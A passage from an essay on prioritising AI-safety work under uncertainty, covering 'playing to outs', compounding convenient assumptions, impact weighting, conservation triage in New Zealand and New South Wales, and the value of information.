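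The rule of aiming at 50% also leaves out how likely each world is. Suppose the pessimist in the table moved one percentage point of belief from the hard world to a third possible world with even odds. One bit would add 16.7 points in that world but only 0.17 points overall, a tenth of what it adds through the 40% world.

### Playing to outs

Card players often plan around their "outs", the few events that could still let them win. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, gives the example of a player who will lose unless the next card is End Hostilities, which destroys all the creatures in play. The player can make the normal moves or hold a creature back in hand as if that card were certain to come. The choice matters only if the card comes, since the player otherwise loses either way. If it does come, the player will probably still lose after making the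 normal moves, but will probably win after holding the creature back. The player is therefore no worse off assuming that the card will come, even if the deck contains only one copy.

Jeffrey Ladish borrowed the phrase in 2022 for *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky's proposal to measure work in dignity points. Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but found its name discouraging. He warned readers not to bet on a particular clever scheme. Since nobody has a list of humanity's outs, he thought playing to them might mean spending most of the time looking for them. That search could include looking for promising research ideas, exceptional researchers or policies that would give people more time.

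He did allow one kind of optimistic planning. A successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thought it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. Forethought reaches a similar rule from its model of survival and flourishing: someone who works on one of several factors that multiply together should act optimistically about the others. Suppose a researcher is designing a test that detects deceptive AI systems. The test achieves nothing if companies ignore the results, so the researcher should design it for a company that would act on them. But when choosing between the test and a campaign to make companies listen, the researcher should use the real probability that companies will act on the results.

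### What goes wrong with convenient assumptions

Yudkowsky had earlier attacked a careless form of this reasoning in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). In this dialogue, Coral, a computer security expert, thinks the head of a drone company doesn't understand security at all, and she puts the odds against a secure product at 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice might improve the odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0%. She would gladly help a project that started with a 15% chance, where the same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise it to 47%.

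Amber then suggests assuming that everything Coral has said is false, because she can win only if it is. Coral can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, but she calls doing it more often "sheer madness". Amber's reasoning resembles the calculation for the two worlds, since she also sees that her efforts matter mostly if things are better than they look. But she proposes to forget how unlikely her better world is, while the researcher in that calculation still believes the easier world has a probability of only 10%.

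In 2022 Yudkowsky added that people who reason like this rarely count how often they do it. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it isn't. Suppose each convenient assumption independently has a 30% chance of being true. After two assumptions, the person is planning for a world with a 9% probability, which falls to 2.7% after three and 0.24% after five. Even a plan certain to save humanity in that last world would add at most 0.24 percentage points to the chance of survival. One bit of ordinary progress adds more than seven times as much for the pessimist with two possible worlds. Because each assumption seemed no more reckless than the one before, the person may still feel that they are making a 30% bet.

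Multiplying the assumptions' individual probabilities gives too low a result if the assumptions tend to be true together. If the first of five assumptions has a 30% chance, and each later one has a 70% chance given those before it, the probability of all five is about 7%. Someone who wants to rely on several assumptions should therefore estimate how likely each one is given the earlier ones, and write down the running product.

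Serious plans can have the same weakness. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* (2026) counts eight conditions in a safety plan that Google published in April 2025, and argues that the plan fails if any one is false. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be 43%. The essay considers this the best plan any leading AI company had published, but recommends combining measures that depend on different conditions. A plan that needs three measures to work, each with an independent 50% chance, has a 12.5% chance of success. If any one measure is enough, the chance is 87.5%. Real backups rarely do that well, because a single surprise, such as very fast AI progress, can defeat several at once.

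Yudkowsky's main objection, though, was that he expects the survivors to be people who faced how bad things were and had done the kind of preparation his dignity points reward, rather than people saved because someone bet everything on an unlikely scheme that happened to work. Suppose twenty discoveries could each make the problem easier, all are equally likely, and only one will happen. A plan that needs one particular discovery is useful in one of those twenty possible worlds, while preparation that helps with any of them is useful in all twenty.

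If Karnofsky's more hopeful view in *Success without dignity* (2023) is right, many of the worlds where humanity survives have no dramatic turning point. Since neither he nor Yudkowsky can observe those worlds to check, preparation that would help under both views, such as training more people to evaluate AI systems, is safer than preparation that suits only one.

Yudkowsky also thinks that these schemes tend to do harm. They take people and money away from work that would help in more likely worlds, and their inventors can dismiss criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. He says that in a field this unfamiliar, a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working has a 0% chance in real life. He compares the field to rocket prototypes and computer security, where unforeseen problems are common. That comparison supports lowering the estimate a lot, but he gives no record of past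 schemes that would justify lowering it to zero.

### Unknown outs and other players

Ladish agreed with most of this, and his critics focused on the card comparison. Magic players know what is in their deck, so they can often work out exactly which cards would save them, whereas people working on AI risk don't know all of humanity's outs, and some they think they have may not be real. One commenter pointed out that an out could be that the next few turns go less badly than feared, in which case a player who makes sound moves will usually do better than one who sacrifices everything for a particular card. Another compared good preparation to tidying a computer program when nobody knows where the bugs are.

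Ladish answered that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people will have found outs and played to them. But he said he didn't know of any outs, and was working on things that one might require. In practice, this is very close to Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for a surprise that nobody can specify.

Another commenter imagined a hundred people, with no shared leadership, all playing to their outs and often working against each other. A card player doesn't have this problem, because one person controls the whole hand. Suppose one group thinks humanity can survive only if the most careful AI company stays ahead, and another thinks it can survive only if every company stops. The first group helps the careful company raise money and hire engineers, while the second tries to shut it down. Each may be acting sensibly on its own assumption, but much of their effort cancels out.

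People can usefully plan for different possible worlds as long as their plans don't interfere with each other. If one team studies how to detect deception and another prepares an international agreement, humanity is better protected than if both teams did the same work. Before betting on one scenario, people should ask how their plan would affect everyone else's chances if the world turns out differently. A plan that would only waste its own budget is far easier to defend than one that would ruin other people's work.

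The dispute between Ladish and Yudkowsky is therefore mostly about wording. Both want to maximise the chance of survival and reject betting on a comfortable assumption, and Ladish himself calls the two strategies identical. The critics asked how well anyone can identify an out in advance and how separate groups can avoid undermining each other, and these questions about strategy remain whichever name people use. The names may still matter psychologically, by affecting how people feel and how carefully they think.

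### Weighting by impact

In 2023 a contributor to the same debate proposed fixing this by weighting by impact instead of conditioning on it. Conditioning on a world means planning as if it were certain. To weight by impact, planners estimate each world's probability and the difference that effort makes in it separately, then multiply the two at the end to get that world's weight.

The contributor's example was the public appetite for AI regulation, on a scale from 0 to 10. The probability is highest at 0 and falls in a straight line to zero at 10. Effort matters most around 5, because with much less appetite any law that passes will be too weak, and with much more, governments will pass good laws anyway. The result below assumes that the chance of success follows a logistic curve centred on 5, with each point on the scale adding 1.5 to the natural log-odds.

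| Appetite for regulation | Probability | Share of the available impact |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 64% | 24% |
| 4 to 6 | 20% | 64% |
| Above 6 | 16% | 12% |

Nearly two thirds of the impact lies between 4 and 6, a range with a probability of only 20%. A campaigner who assumes the value will fall in that range will prepare for roughly the right conditions but will forget that there is an 80% chance of facing different ones. The campaigner will also miss that the range below 4 contains about twice as much of the available impact as the range above 6, because effort is equally weak at 3 and at 7 but low values are more likely.

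Conditioning can also lead to choosing the wrong project. The pessimist with two possible worlds could condition on the easier one, since it provides 95% of the gain from a general improvement. Suppose a specialised project would do nothing in the easier world but would add five bits in the hard one, raising survival there from 0.1% to 3.1%. Someone who considers only the easier world would value this project at zero. But because the hard world has a probability of 90%, the project would add 2.7 percentage points to overall survival, compared with 1.7 from one bit in the easier world.

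A planner may also misjudge how much effort would help in each world. They might put all their effort into a promising world with a probability of 5%, when effort would work just as well in a seemingly hopeless world with a probability of 10%. The second world would deserve twice the weight, but they would discover this only if they kept spending some time on worlds that looked hopeless.

A planner has to multiply the importance of the work by its chance of success in each world before adding the results. finm illustrates this with two puzzles. One pays $1,000, but a player has only about a 0.1% chance of solving it in an hour. The other pays $1 and is trivially easy. A coin toss decides which puzzle a player gets. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about 50%, so a careless player might expect to win $250. The correct figure is about $1, because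 the large prize always comes with the nearly impossible puzzle. Someone who multiplies the average importance of AI safety work by its average chance of success can make the same mistake.

*Timelines to what?* (2026) applies weighting to a career choice, starting from a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of when people will make the decisions that most affect how AI turns out. He puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The essay then assumes that work before 2029 is three times as effective as work in 2029–2036, because fewer people are working on the problem and it is clearer which companies and governments matter. It assumes that work after 2036 is a third as effective as work in 2029–2036. With these weights, the four shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

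Suppose a student is considering a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027 and would make their work 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Using Greenblatt's original shares, the degree narrowly beats skipping it, by 63 to 60, because the student gives up the 15 points before 2029 and gains 40% on the 45 points from 2029 to 2036. After the adjustment for effectiveness, the degree loses by roughly 60 to 87. The essay says its multipliers could be totally wrong, but this result doesn't depend on a factor as large as three. The degree loses if work before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as effective as work in the following eight years.

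Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also compares how valuable the futures being saved would be. It roughly estimates that a future without AI takeover would be 30 to 50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if this happens by the end of 2027. The main reason is that a sudden early transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. At the upper end of that range, someone would have to cut takeover risk by more than 1.5 times as many percentage points in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 scenario to do more good there. Experienced researchers who can start immediately might manage this, but a funder with billions to spend probably couldn't, because new organisations need years to use so much money well. Two people with the same beliefs about the future may therefore have good reason to plan for different worlds.

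### When to resign

Conditioning on success also makes people overlook the option of giving up. The contributor who proposed weighting by impact imagined a card player who values a win at $100 and the time saved by resigning at $1. Playing on is worth $100 times the chance of winning, so the player should resign once that chance falls below 1%. A player who assumes the right card will come won't notice when the chance falls that low. Wizards of the Coast likewise advises players to concede only to save time or to hide information before a later game.

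One of Ladish's commenters raised the same problem. A drastic or expensive action might be worth a great deal of pain if it improves humanity's chance of survival by 2%, but perhaps not if it improves it by 0.02%. In either case the action could be the best out available, and a person whose only rule is to play to their outs would take it.

The 1% threshold in the card game does not mean that people should stop working on AI safety when humanity's chance of survival falls below 1%. Resigning reduces a player's chance of winning to zero, so playing on adds that entire chance. But when a researcher quits, everyone else's work continues, so only that researcher's marginal impact is lost.

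## What conservation triage teaches about ranking nearly hopeless cases

Conservation agencies must decide which cases to leave alone. The Australian state of New South Wales lists more than 1,100 animals, plants and ecological communities as threatened. Its main rescue programme works on fewer than a third of them, according to the state Audit Office's *Threatened species and ecological communities* (August 2024).

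Conservationists call this kind of choice triage, a term from emergency medicine. After a disaster, doctors first treat the people whose survival depends on treatment, setting aside those who will recover without help and those who will die even with it. In conservation, triage means allocating money according to expected benefit per unit of cost, so some species in need get nothing. Conservationists have allocated real budgets this way for more than a decade, and auditors have reviewed some of the results.

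### Scoring a species

The best-known method is the Project Prioritization Protocol. Scientists from New Zealand and Australia published it in 2009, and New Zealand's Department of Conservation was the first agency to use it. Until then, most academic advice was to rank species by how endangered or valuable they were. Those rankings leave out the cost of helping a species and whether the help is likely to work.

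Planners begin with a common goal, such as a 95% chance that a species will still exist in 50 years. For each species, they list every action needed to reach the goal and where it has to happen. This list is the species' project. Experts then estimate three numbers. The benefit, B, is the species' chance of survival if the project works minus its chance without the project. The chance of success, S, is how likely the project is to work if somebody pays for it. The cost, C, covers every action on the list. Planners can also give each species a weight, W, for instance to favour one that has no close living relatives. The project's score is:

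E = W × B × S / C

Planners fund the project with the highest score, then the next, and continue down the list until the money runs out.

Under the protocol, experts separately estimate a species' chance of survival without the project, which is the default forecast. In New South Wales, they had to assume that the species would get only the general protection that nature reserves and planning rules already provide. Planners calculate the benefit as the difference between the forecasts with and without the project, so a poor outlook alone doesn't make work on a species seem worthless or especially valuable.

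Suppose an agency is considering a critically endangered frog and an endangered shrub. New South Wales gave its experts starting values for the chance that a species would survive a century without help, which were 5% for critically endangered species and 30% for endangered ones. The other figures in this example are invented.

| | Frog | Shrub |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without the project | 5% | 30% |
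| Survival if the project works | 95% | 95% |
| Benefit | 90 points | 65 points |
| Chance of success | 20% | 80% |
| Expected gain | 18 points | 52 points |
| Cost | A$4 million | A$0.5 million |
| Expected gain per A$1 million | 4.5 points | 104 points |

The frog is in much more danger, and rescuing it would achieve more, but the shrub scores 23 times as high. For the price of the frog's project, the agency could pay for eight projects like the shrub's and expect to save about four species that would otherwise die out.

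The formula takes danger into account. A species in the mildest category, vulnerable, has a starting value of 90%, so a project that raises it to 95% has a benefit of only five points, compared with 90 for the frog. The frog ranks low because its rescue is expensive and will probably fail. If the same work cost A$100,000, the frog would score 180 points per million dollars and overtake the shrub, even though its chance of success would still be 20%. A planner who cares more about frogs can give this one a higher weight, but the weight would have to be more than 23 times the shrub's to change the order.

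The chance of success is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. *A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment*, by Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues, describes how New South Wales estimated it. For each action, experts estimated how likely it was that managers could carry it out, that it would control the threat, and that the species would then respond. Poison baiting for foxes, for example, could fail because neighbours objected, the foxes survived, or the species kept declining after the foxes were gone. Planners multiplied the three probabilities for each action, then multiplied the results for all the actions in a project to get its chance of success.

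The product of the actions' probabilities of success shrinks quickly as the list of actions gets longer, as it does with the conditions in an AI safety plan. The lowest product in the New South Wales data was about one in 80,000. If some of the actions are backups for others, multiplying their probabilities makes a well-protected species look hopeless.

Funding down the list can also go wrong when projects are large compared with the budget. Suppose an agency has A$1 million. Its top-ranked project costs A$600,000 and saves 0.6 species in expectation, and two others each cost A$500,000 and save 0.45. If the agency funds the top project first, it can't afford either of the others and saves 0.6 species. It would save 0.9 by funding the other two instead. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, because the aim is to fill a limited space with the most valuable set of items. The loss is tiny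 with hundreds of small projects, but an agency with a handful of big ones should compare whole sets of projects.

### What the scores changed

The protocol's designers first tried it on 32 threatened species in New Zealand. They compared five rankings: the protocol with and without weights for the value of each species, cost alone, value alone, and threat status alone. Without weights, the budget covered 16 projects. With weights it covered 11, because some of the most valued species were expensive or difficult to save. Ranking by value alone or threat status alone reached fewer species for the same money. The protocol lets people see that favoring the species they value more means five fewer projects, but they still have to decide whether to accept that.

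Agencies can also waste money when they rank threats by how common they are. *Threats, Costs, and Probability of Success* (Butt, Rosner-Katz and colleagues, 2020) compared threats to species in New Zealand, New South Wales and the United States. Invasive species were the most common threat in the first two places, but also the most expensive to manage, partly because managers have to keep trapping and weeding year after year. An expensive action may still be the best choice if it helps many species at once, but a ranking that scores each species separately will undervalue such an action unless planners divide its cost among those species.

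New South Wales used the protocol on a much larger scale. Over 18 months in 2011 and 2012, officials interviewed 262 experts in small groups and planned projects for 368 species, 312 of them plants. They left out species that were too poorly understood, didn't need help yet, ranged too widely to protect at particular sites, or lived mostly in other states. The 50-year cost of a project ranged from about A$17,000 to A$23 million.

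| Species funded, in order of score | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| First 100 | A$0.48 million |
| First 200 | A$1.82 million |
| First 300 | A$4.94 million |
| All 368 | A$9.82 million |

The first hundred projects cost about A$4,800 a year each, and the last 68 cost about A$72,000 each. An agency with a twentieth of the full budget could therefore pay for more than a quarter of the projects. Even with funding, the average chance of success across all 368 projects was only 27%.

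Cost had the most influence on a project's place on the list. Brazill-Boast and colleagues found a strong link between low cost and a high score, but neither benefit nor chance of success was significantly linked to the score. Plants did well because they are usually cheap to look after. Only three of the 80 projects in the top band were for animals, compared with about nine expected by chance. New South Wales had given every species equal weight, so someone who believes that saving a mammal matters more than saving a shrub will dislike this list.

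The state doesn't follow the list mechanically. Brazill-Boast and colleagues warn that funding projects strictly in ranked order would have perverse results, such as ending a project with years of data and loyal volunteers. The government also runs a separate stream for "iconic" species, such as the koala, that are valued for social or cultural reasons. This in effect gives the koala a very large weight without the state having to specify one. The iconic stream's budget for 2016–21 was A$9.1 million, compared with A$24.5 million for species managed at particular sites. With 11 iconic projects and 282 site projects running in 2020–21, each iconic project had between nine and ten times as much money on average.

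### The price of avoiding failure

Public agencies have reason to fear failed projects, because politicians and taxpayers punish waste. In *Effect of risk aversion on prioritizing conservation projects*, Tulloch, Maloney and colleagues calculated how much conservation loses through this caution. They considered projects for 700 threatened species in New Zealand, containing 8,303 actions in total, and a budget of NZ$30 million a year. When they ranked the projects by the protocol with no penalty for risk, the budget paid for 300 species, with an average chance of success of 61%.

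They then tried two ways of being careful. Under the first, managers refuse any project whose chance of success is below a fixed threshold. The second only lowers the scores of uncertain projects, by replacing S in the formula with S − αS(1 − S). The term S(1 − S) measures how uncertain the result is, and α runs from 0, for a manager who doesn't mind risk, to 1, for one who minds it most. At α = 1 the expression equals S², so a 90% chance counts as 81% and a 50% chance counts as 25%.

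| Caution | Species funded with a threshold | Average chance of success | Species funded with a lowered score | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 61% | 300 | 61% |
| 50% | 242 | 71% | 283 | 65% |
| 80% | 165 | 87% | 277 | 68% |
| 100% | 80 | 100% | 267 | 70% |

Managers who insist on certainty get 80 successful projects and no failures. Managers who ignore risk should expect about 183 of their 300 projects (61%) to succeed and about 117 to fail. Avoiding those failures therefore means giving up more than a hundred expected successes. These are counts of successful projects. The number of species saved is different because some would have survived anyway.

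The threshold is wasteful because it excludes cheap, risky projects in favor of safe, expensive ones. Tulloch and colleagues found that managing 270 species with a threshold of 75% would cost NZ$60 million a year, while lowering the scores instead would cover about the same number for half as much. High thresholds also excluded up to a third of the species in the most endangered categories. At the strictest levels, the excluded species were in more danger than those chosen.

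Tulloch and colleagues still see a use for some caution. The list of 300 contains many projects that will fail, and people who hear "300 species" may believe all of them are safe. Lowering the scores makes the results easier to predict and gives up less than a threshold does. An agency could also publish the expected number of failures in advance, which would correct that impression without changing what it funds.

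### Fifteen years of practice

The New South Wales programme, Saving our Species, grew after 2016, when the government committed A$100 million over five years. NSW DCCEEW's *Saving our Species program review 2016–21* (2024), from the state's environment department, reports that the number of species and communities under management rose from 95 to 398. Of the 294 projects it assessed, 262 (89%) were on track to secure their species in the wild.

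The Audit Office's report, published the same month, described the following years less favourably. In 2021 the government cut the five-year commitment to A$75 million. The number of species and communities under management fell from a peak of 450 in 2018–19 to 364 in 2022–23. In that last year the programme took no action for 69% of the species and communities on the state's list and did not count them. About 428 of these were high priorities by the department's own standards. The department met its target for species under effective management for the first time after cutting it from 440 to 230.

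The auditors also examined the department's "on track" rating, which it gave to 85% of the species it assessed in 2022–23. Only 34% of the assessed species had counts showing that the population had met its target. Another 38% got the rating because managers had done the planned work, and 13% got it even though the work against threats had fallen short. The department rated the coastal emu "on track" from 2019 to 2023, although its estimate of the population fell from fewer than 100 birds in 2015 to fewer than 50 by 2023.

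The department argues that a population can take up to ten years to respond, so counts will lag behind good work. That is reasonable, so the 34% doesn't show that the other projects are failing. But if managers rate a project by whether they did what they had planned, they can't tell from the rating that the plan was wrong. Nobody then checks the expert guesses about success that went into the original ranking.

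Neither report tests the ranking itself. That would require comparing its results with those for similar species funded in some other way. Brazill-Boast and colleagues noted that the state planned to carry out complete projects for more than 300 species between 2017 and 2021, against 49 in an earlier period of the same length, but the budget had also grown enormously. The National Parks Association of NSW's *The NSW biodiversity outlook report 2024 has just been released* (2024) reports that the share of listed threatened species the state expects to survive for a century has fallen from 52% to 50% since 2012. Nobody knows whether it would have fallen further without the programme. A newer assessment, NSW DCCEEW's *Saving our Species 2021–26 program evaluation report* (2025), made another eight recommendations for improving the programme.

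New Zealand, where the method began, has had similar trouble putting it into practice. Office of the Auditor-General's *Department of Conservation* calls it logical for the department to prioritise, since managing the country's biodiversity takes more resources than the department has. In 2012, the Auditor-General made eight recommendations, two of them about prioritising. RNZ's *DOC making little progress on biodiversity recommendations* (2016) reported that the department had made limited progress on the recommendations. In May 2025, the government was again asking the public how to choose species and habitats for action, and RNZ (2025) reported that more than 4,000 species were threatened or at risk.

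### The case against triage

Many conservationists reject triage altogether. *Triage in Conservation* (Hayward, Baldi and Castley, 2018) collects arguments from both sides. In it, John Vucetich, Michael Nelson and Jeremy Bruskotter argue that the comparison with medicine fails. Doctors at a disaster have to work with the staff and supplies they have, whereas a government can decide to spend more on conservation. Doctors also agree that every patient's life matters, while society has no such agreement about species, so leaving a frog off the list may reflect indifference rather than necessity.

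Ralf Buckley, in the same collection, treats conservation as a political contest in which each side watches the other for signals. When conservationists publish a list of species they are willing to lose, they tell their opponents that some extinctions are acceptable. A developer can then ask why a forest should be off limits if the government has already given up on the animals in it. Paul Woodcock and Matt Hayward add that costs change over time, so a species that is too expensive to save today may be affordable to save in ten years if it survives until then.

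Conservation budgets can change. In New South Wales, the Saving our Species program received about A$8 million for its first four years, A$100 million for the next five and A$75 million for the five after that. In June 2026 the state government announced an increase for the next three years, which the Greens welcomed but called too small in *More actual ambition is needed to Save our Species* (2026).

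The best-known reply is *Environmental triage*, a post on the environmental economics blog Pannell Discussions. It argues that governments already practise triage, because they leave most threatened species without effective protection, but that they don't admit it or do it well. Hugh Possingham, one of the protocol's designers, commented on the post that "triage is just choosing, and who doesn't choose?" The post cites a study of 7,000 possible conservation projects in Australia, in which the best 5% were about 330 times better value than the median project. Agencies that refuse to compare projects may therefore be giving up far more benefit than any likely budget increase would bring.

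The factor of 330 exaggerates what better choices can achieve. It compares the best projects with a typical one, and an agency that chooses carelessly will still pick some good ones by luck. It is also based on estimates, and a project can reach the top of a list because somebody was too optimistic about it. But even if ranking only doubles what each dollar achieves, it is worth doing unless it causes the government to cut the budget by more than half.

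People disagree about whether open triage would shrink the budget. The post argues that it would increase it, because people would be outraged to learn which species the government was abandoning, and treasury officials would trust a programme that could show what it bought. One reader, who restores damaged land for a living, expected governments and industry to use the method as an excuse, as they had with schemes that let developers destroy habitat in one place if they pay for it elsewhere. Brazill-Boast and colleagues take the A$100 million as evidence that a transparent ranking appeals to politicians. But the money was part of a package that also changed the state's rules on land and wildlife, so the government may have had other reasons to spend it. The later cut doesn't prove that open triage shrinks the budget, either.

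Conservationists can rank campaigning for a bigger budget alongside their other projects. Suppose a campaign costs A$1 million and has a 10% chance of raising the budget by A$25 million. It would bring in A$2.5 million on average, and conservationists should pay for it if that money would do more good than spending the A$1 million elsewhere. The critics are right that a ranking that treats the budget as fixed will leave this option out. But they haven't shown that conservationists would be better off without a ranking, because conservationists who won only part of the money they asked for would still have to choose which projects to fund.

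Kerrie Wilson and Elizabeth Law, also writing in Hayward and colleagues' collection, regard triage as above all an ethical decision. They want planners to consider a wider range of moral views and to be open about their aims and the risks. The formula counts species saved, so unless someone changes the weights, it would favor saving two ordinary plants over one unique animal. It also leaves out fairness and any duty to a species that people drove close to extinction. Such duties may justify giving some species a higher weight, but they can't make an ineffective project work.

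### Patients declared past saving

Conservation triage does the most harm when people wrongly judge a species hopeless. In 1980 just five black robins were left, all on New Zealand's Chatham Islands, and only one female, Old Blue, was still breeding successfully. The conservationist Don Merton and his team moved her eggs into the nests of another species, which raised the chicks while she laid again. There are now more than 200 black robins, all descended from her.

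By the early 1980s the California condor was down to about two dozen birds, and biologists proposed to capture the survivors and breed them. Friends of the Earth and other groups objected, and some opponents argued that the species should die with dignity in the wild instead of living in cages. Yudkowsky uses similar words in his "dignity points", but he awards them for any effort that improves the odds of survival. The biologists captured the last wild condor in 1987. More than 500 are alive today, over half of them in the wild. The rescue was also one of the most expensive in American history, so its success doesn't show that it was the best use of the money.

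The vaquita, a small porpoise in Mexico's Gulf of California, has fallen to around ten animals because it drowns in fishing nets. An attempt to take some into captivity ended in 2017 when a captured female died. Simulations based on the animals' genomes, published in 2022, suggested that inbreeding had not doomed the species, although many people had assumed it had. They put the chance of extinction within 50 years at 6% if deaths in nets stopped completely, but at more than half if deaths fell by only 80%. In the protocol's terms, the vaquita would probably survive if a project worked, but efforts to get fishermen and governments to stop the netting are unlikely to succeed. Someone who says the vaquita is past saving should say whether they doubt its biology or the people around it, because a new law could change only what people do.

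People retell rescues like these because they succeeded. Finding out how often experts are wrong would require a full list of the species they had called hopeless, including the many forgotten ones. Official records contain a few clues. New South Wales listed the plains rat as extinct until 2021, then moved it to the mildest threat category. The rat still got no money in the 2021–26 budget because the department hadn't finished the plan required for funding. Officials also make the opposite mistake. In 2019, they reviewed the species that supposedly needed no immediate help and moved 66 of them to more urgent groups. Most of the rest have had no monitoring since. Delay can also drive a species extinct even when everybody recognises the danger, as happened with the Christmas Island pipistrelle, an Australian bat.

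The estimates behind the rankings deserve only moderate trust. The New South Wales planners simulated the ranking 10,500 times, varying each estimate according to the experts' stated confidence in it. A typical project could move about 60 places out of 368. Those near the top and bottom moved about 35 and those in the middle about 80, so the planners sorted projects into five broad bands. This suggests that the ranking separates very good projects from very bad ones but is imprecise about the rest. The simulation also depends on the experts judging their own confidence correctly, so it would miss an error that all of them shared. Computer models don't resolve this uncertainty, because a study in Hayward and colleagues' collection found that other scientists often couldn't reproduce published models of whether a species would persist.

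In 1967 William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, made a much more dangerous judgement of this kind, about people, in their book *Famine 1975!*. They predicted that hunger would soon overwhelm the poor countries and that the United States wouldn't have enough food for all of them. They proposed to sort countries as army doctors sort the wounded, and to send nothing to those they thought couldn't be saved, including India and Egypt.

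The United States kept sending grain to India, which was suffering a severe drought. Indian farmers were already planting new varieties of wheat with far larger harvests, and the country's wheat production roughly doubled within about five years. The famine the Paddocks had predicted for 1975 never came. Their mistakes included leaving out work already under way, which belongs in any default forecast, and judging a whole country hopeless without asking what each shipment of food would achieve. A shipment can keep people alive through a drought even if the country's long-term prospects are terrible.

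If the United States had followed the Paddocks' advice, millions of Indians might have starved, and the Paddocks would have seemed right. Abandoning a case can make the forecast that justified it come true. It also ends the monitoring that could have exposed the mistake, as with the species that New South Wales no longer counts. An agency that drops a case can limit this danger by continuing to check on it cheaply and writing down in advance what would make it reconsider.

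### One patient instead of hundreds

An agency that gives up on the frog can expect to save about four other species with the money, but people who give up on preventing an AI catastrophe have no other humanity to save. Donors can still move their money to other good causes. But people who have decided to work on AI risk can only choose which projects to abandon, and a low chance of human survival isn't a reason to abandon a project.

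This also weakens the case for playing safe. A conservation manager may reasonably prefer a predictable number of rescued species to a larger but less certain one, but that reason doesn't apply to humanity, which is a single case. A project with a 10% chance of raising humanity's chance of survival by five percentage points adds half a point on average, as much as a project that is certain to add half a point. If both cost the same and neither can do harm, a researcher who prefers the certain one is considering their own record of success, which doesn't affect whether humanity survives.

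Conservation planners can mostly treat the frog and the shrub separately, but AI safety projects all act on the same outcome and often depend on each other. Suppose a test for deceptive AI systems would add 0.1 points by itself because companies would ignore the results, and a law requiring such tests would add 0.1 points by itself because no good test exists. Together they might add two points, but a planner who scores them one at a time will reject both. Projects can also overlap. If either of two projects would prevent the same disaster, the second adds almost nothing.

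A reader of Pannell Discussions made this objection about nature, arguing that an environment is a connected system and nobody can buy it piece by piece. The blog's author replied that planners should take the connections into account but still have to divide the work into parts of some size to decide anything. The protocol already accounts for connections within each species by scoring all the necessary actions as one project. AI safety as a whole is more like one of these projects than like the list of 368, so its planners should score the test and the law as a package, then ask what the package would lose without each part.

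The largest difference is in the evidence. Conservationists have seen many species recover or die out, and they take their starting estimates of survival from models of extinction risk. Even so, New South Wales could confirm a good response in only a third of the species it assessed. Nobody has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of superhuman AI. Researchers can partly test whether an action will control the threat, for example by checking whether a monitoring tool catches today's AI systems misbehaving, but they can only guess whether humanity would then survive.

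The part of triage that does carry over is ranking projects by what they achieve for their cost, instead of ranking problems by severity. Lists of AI risks usually rank the problems. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, for example, experts rated kinds of risk by their chance of causing catastrophic harm. Those ratings help a donor see where the danger lies, but not which projects to fund.

Suppose everyone agrees that losing control of a vastly superhuman AI is the gravest danger. A $50 million research programme on it has a 1% chance of working, and would add ten percentage points to the chance of survival if it did. Its expected gain is 0.1 points, or 0.002 per million dollars. A $5 million project to improve the monitoring of today's AI agents addresses a smaller danger. It has a 40% chance of working and would add half a point if it did. Its expected gain is 0.2 points, or 0.04 per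 million dollars, which is 20 times as much for the money. Now suppose someone could test the central idea of the large programme for $1 million, with the same 1% chance of adding ten points. The expected gain would be 0.1 points per million dollars, so this project would rank above both, even though it addresses the same danger as the large programme and is just as likely to fail.

All these numbers are guesses. If the monitoring project's benefit, chance of success and cost are each too favourable by a factor of two, its true score is an eighth of the estimate, but it still ranks above the large programme. If the large programme's three numbers are also each too unfavourable by a factor of two, the order reverses. A researcher who can't rule out errors that large should do what New South Wales did and sort the projects into a few broad bands instead of ranking them individually.

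## Whether to act now, study first or wait

When estimates are too rough to rank projects one by one, a researcher can try to improve the estimates before choosing, by running an experiment, asking experts or waiting to see how AI develops. All of these take time, and a project that starts late may achieve less. The value of information is how much better the chosen project turns out, on average, if the researcher answers a question before choosing. The question is worth answering first if that improvement is greater than the loss from the delay.

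### What a perfect answer is worth

Suppose a research group thinks there is an 80% chance that preventing an AI catastrophe is hard and a 20% chance that it is moderately difficult. The group can carry out only one of two plans. The table shows how many percentage points each plan would add to humanity's chance of survival.

| | If hard (80%) | If moderate (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
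| Plan Y | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Best plan for each case | 2 (Y) | 10 (X) | 3.6 |

If the group has to choose now, it should choose X. If it could first learn how difficult the problem is, it would choose Y in the hard case and X in the moderate one, for an average of 3.6 points. The difference, 1.6 points, is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* gives the general formula, which comes from the decision theorists Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. In simplified notation, it is:

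EVPI = E[max u(a, s)] − max E[u(a, s)]

Here u(a, s) is what action a achieves if the state of the world is s, "max" means taking the best action, and E is the average over all states, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the average result when the best action is chosen separately for each state. The second is the highest average result that any single action achieves across all states.

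All of the 1.6 points come from the answer the group already thought likely, that the problem is hard. If the group learns this, it switches to Y and gains two points that it would otherwise have missed. If it learns that the problem is moderate, it carries on with X, as it would have done anyway.

Delay can cancel this benefit. If waiting for the answer reduces every gain by a fraction L, the group can expect 3.6 × (1 − L) points. If L is more than about 44%, that is less than the 2.0 points from starting X today, so the group should act at once.

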